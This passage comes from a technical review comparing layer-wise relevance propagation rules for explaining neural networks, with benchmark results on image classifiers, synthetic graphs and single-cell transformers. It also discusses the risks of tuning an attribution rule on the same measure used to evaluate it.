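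Using the flat rule in the first layer made little difference on VGG-16 with α = 1, where the weighted score was 1.7043 with it and 1.7044 without it. Its effect with α = 2 is uncertain because the ImageNet results list the uniform αβ-rule twice, with weighted scores of 1.797 and 1.702. One of these entries is probably the composite without the flat rule. On CaffeNet, the flat rule raised the composite's score from 2.48 to 2.72 with α = 2 but lowered it from 2.66 to 2.60 with α = 1. Localisation scores alone are therefore not enough reason to recommend the flat rule.

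Of the two uniform rules, the basic rule beat the αβ-rule with α = 1 on CaffeNet but lost to it on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the basic rule's decline to VGG-16's greater depth, which makes its derivatives noisier. The two networks were also tested on different photographs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of having several classes in one picture.

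### Uniform rules on VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny

Gibaru and Nyiri's comparison is more recent and uses more measures, but includes only uniform rules, several of them their own. They calculated ABPC on 200 photographs by blurring patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and localisation on 200 photographs of cats and dogs. For class dependence, they used 50 further photographs. The results for VGG-16 were:

| Rule | Share of the score left to biases | ABPC | Relevance on the animal | Correlation between two classes |
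|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 92% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| z+-rule | 16% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| LRPN, α = 2 and β = 1 | 32% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| LRPN weighted by activity | 10% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn propagation | 9% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn with negative contributions | 40% | 0.427 | 0.820 | 1.00 |
| Random heatmap | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

The basic rule scored barely better than chance on ABPC, while its localisation was poor but clearly above chance. This difference fits the way each measure handles signs. The deletion test sums positive and negative pixel values within each patch, so they nearly cancel, whereas the localisation measure uses absolute values, which can't cancel. The basic rule's output thus contained some information about where the animal was, but summing over patches removed most of it.

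The share of relevance left to the biases is a poor guide to quality. Sinkhorn propagation left the smallest share to the biases, but it had the second-lowest ABPC and put only 64% of its relevance on the animal, which covered 58% of the image on average. LRPN with α = 2 and β = 1 left twice as much to the biases as the z+-rule, yet it matched that rule's ABPC and had the best localisation. The share matters to a user who wants to account for the whole score in terms of pixels, but it doesn't measure how well the heatmap ranks them.

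The most troubling results are in the last column, where every rule except the basic one ranked the pixels almost identically for the two highest-scoring classes. These rules also had the best ABPC. Some similarity is reasonable, because the two classes may be closely related and both depend on the same object. But a correlation of 1.00 means that a good ABPC on such photographs doesn't require a heatmap specific to the class. Even LRPN with α = 2 and β = 1, which assigns negative relevance in every layer, reached 1.00. The comparison didn't include the recipe's remedy, which uses the basic rule in the dense layers and another rule in the layers below.

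The rules ranked differently on ConvNeXt-Tiny. The basic rule and LRPN with α = 1 and β = 0, which is the z+-rule with its fallback, both had an ABPC of 0.216. On VGG-16, the z+-rule's ABPC had been eight times the basic rule's. LRPN weighted by activity, which had been slightly behind on VGG-16, came first on ConvNeXt-Tiny with 0.249.

Another test kept the 10% most relevant pixels of each photograph and blurred the rest. ConvNeXt-Tiny still classified 47% of the photographs correctly when the pixels were selected with activity weighting, compared with 41% for LRPN with α = 1 and β = 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, the setting that localised best on VGG-16, the absolute relevances added up to 21 times the score in the median photograph. This setting amplifies relevance heavily on a network where many neurons have contributions of both signs.

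### Rules on graphs with a known answer

In image studies, researchers can only guess which pixels a network ought to use. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) built small graphs in which they knew which nodes carried the signal. Each graph had 8 to 12 nodes with one number per node, and a network with three graph layers had to classify the signal as raised or lowered. The signal was in one node (a "needle"), a central node and its neighbours (a "hub"), a connected group (a "pathway") or a chain (a "cascade").

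The table gives the share of absolute relevance on the nodes that carried the signal:

| Rule | Needle | Hub | Pathway | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| γ-rule | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| αβ-rule | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| z+-rule | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

For hubs, pathways and cascades, the ε- and γ-rules always gave the most relevance to a correct node, while the other two rules did so in only 60% to 64% of graphs. This is the reverse of the result on VGG-16, where the basic rule did worst. The ε-rule closely resembles the basic rule when ε is small.

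This may be partly due to how Higgins and colleagues programmed the z+-rule. Their version keeps only positive inputs and positive weights, not all positive contributions. In half of the graphs the signal was a lowered value, which is negative, so the rule gave those nodes no relevance in the first layer. This can't be the full explanation, since the αβ-rule found a correct node about as rarely, even though it also distributes relevance to negative contributions.

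Higgins and colleagues also report how often at least one correct node was among the five most relevant. In the pathway graphs, 5 of the 12 nodes were correct, so a random ranking would succeed 97% of the time. The z+-rule succeeded 93% of the time, which is below chance, and the other rules succeeded every time, which is only slightly above it. For needles, a random ranking of 8 nodes would succeed in 62.5% of graphs, and the rules succeeded in 69% to 80%.

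The needle results also depend heavily on the individual network. When Higgins and colleagues compared the ε-rule with other kinds of explanation in a separate experiment, it put 65% of its relevance on the needle. In the comparison of rules, it put only 16% there. The ε-rule's score thus varied more between the two trained networks than the scores of the four rules varied on one of them. A rule can't point to the right node if the network hasn't learned to use it, and the network in the comparison of rules classified 80% of the test graphs correctly, while the one in the separate experiment classified all of them correctly.

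Methods that perform similarly on small graphs can disagree on real data. On all four kinds of graph, the ε-rule and integrated gradients put almost the same share of relevance on the correct nodes. Higgins and colleagues then explained a network that distinguished breast cancer from healthy tissue by the activity of thousands of genes. Integrated gradients gave the cancer gene MYC and its neighbours 11.2 times as much relevance per gene as genes elsewhere, while the ε-rule gave them 2.5 times as much. Without knowing which genes the network used, we can't tell which method was more accurate.

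### Attention rules on single-cell transformers

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) compared holding attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, with using AttnLRP. They tested both on three transformers that identify a cell's type from its gene activity. Two were language models, Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B, which receive each cell as a list of gene names ordered by activity. The third, scGPT, receives both the gene names and their activity values.

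They removed genes from most to least relevant and in reverse, and combined the areas under the two curves of the predicted class's score into one number, which is larger for a better explanation:

| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with attention held fixed | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| AttnLRP | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| Gradient × input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
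| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

AttnLRP did better on two models and worse on the third. The earlier tests on film reviews were also split, with each treatment doing better on one data set. All these differences are small compared with the gap between either treatment and gradient × input, so on this evidence, using LRP rules for a transformer's products and normalisation layers matters much more than choosing between the two treatments.

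Integrated gradients nearly matched LRP on Pythia-410M but did far worse than a random ranking on scGPT, so testing it only on Pythia-410M would have led to the wrong conclusion about scGPT.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also simulated cells with 128 genes, so they knew which genes regulated which others, and trained a transformer to predict what happens when one gene is disturbed. The transformer's error was 0.855, worse than the 0.606 from always predicting the average disturbed cell. The known regulatory relationships are therefore a weaker standard for judging heatmaps than they seem, because a heatmap that disagrees with them may accurately describe a model that hasn't learned those relationships.

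The choice of control affected the conclusion too. In a test where only some of the regulatory links were revealed, LRP found the genes regulated by the disturbed gene more often than randomly chosen genes. But it did no better on the real network than on rewired networks in which each gene kept its number of connections. It had picked out genes that respond strongly in general, without separating direct from indirect effects.

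In the Lorenz-63 study by Higgs, Jones and colleagues, the correct explanation depended on the baseline. This also limits what any ranking of methods can mean, because scoring methods with different baselines against the same answer favours whichever method shares the answer's baseline.

### Does any ranking hold?

No ranking of the LRP rules holds across all these networks. The z+-rule beat the basic rule on VGG-16 in two independent studies, which used different photographs and different measures. It did worse than the basic rule on CaffeNet and much worse on the graphs, and it tied on ConvNeXt-Tiny when given its fallback. Depth is a likely reason, because the basic rule's noise grows with the number of layers and that rule did best on the shallower networks. But depth can't be the only reason, because ConvNeXt-Tiny is also deep.

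On deep networks, plain gradient × input did badly in every deletion test described here, which covered VGG-16 (where it is the same as the basic rule), ConvNeXt-Tiny and all three single-cell transformers. In the earlier test on the image transformer ViT-B/16, it was no better than a random ranking. These results are good evidence against using activation times weight uniformly as a derivative in such networks, but much weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

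The evidence for composites is promising but limited. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested them on only two classifiers and with one kind of measure, and the composites' advantage was clearest when several classes appeared in the same photograph. Gibaru and Nyiri could have tested whether composites lower the correlation between classes without reducing ABPC, but they left composites out of their later comparison.

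### Tuning a rule on the test that judges it

A composite has many settings, such as α, γ, ε and the layer at which one rule replaces another. An obvious way to choose them is to try many combinations and keep the one with the best score. How much evidence that score provides depends on what is done after the search.

The example network shows why a match at a single setting of γ is weak evidence for the γ-rule. The Shapley values are 7.5 for x1 and −3.5 for x2. With γ = 0.1, h1 sends 11/2 = 5.5 to x1 and −9/2 = −4.5 to x2, and adding the messages from h2 gives the inputs exactly 7.5 and −3.5. Both methods conserve the score, so the two inputs' values have the same sum under each. Only one value therefore had to match, and γ could be chosen to make it match.

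The match is a coincidence and does not hold when x2 is 0.5 instead of 1. The score is then 8 and the Shapley values are 9.75 and −1.75, but the γ-rule with γ = 0.1 gives 11.31 and −3.31. Matching the Shapley values here would take γ = 0.55.

Testing the chosen setting on new inputs therefore solves part of the problem. If γ = 0.1 had also worked on inputs that weren't used to choose it, the agreement would have been evidence. Higgins and colleagues' work lacks this check, though they combined explanation methods rather than LRP rules. They searched for the best weights for combining four methods, and judged the result by how highly it ranked four well-known cancer genes. The search gave LRP a weight of zero and moved MYC from rank 151 to rank 54. With only four genes and no separate test set, it is hard to know whether the weights would suit other genes.

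Rezaei Jafari and colleagues handled this more carefully. They developed their analysis on one simulated cell type and looked at a second, in which half the regulatory links were different, only after they had finalized the procedure. The results were similar for both.

New data can't correct a flaw in the measure, however. A rule tuned for ABPC on one set of photographs may well keep its high ABPC on another and still produce the same heatmap for every class, as the z+-rule nearly does on VGG-16. Tuning for localisation is also risky, because it favours rules that outline objects even when the network relied on the background, which is when a user most needs the heatmap to be right. After tuning on one measure, it is therefore more informative to test the rule with a different measure on different images. A composite tuned to localise objects, for example, could be tested by deletion and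 by comparing its heatmaps for two classes in the same photograph.
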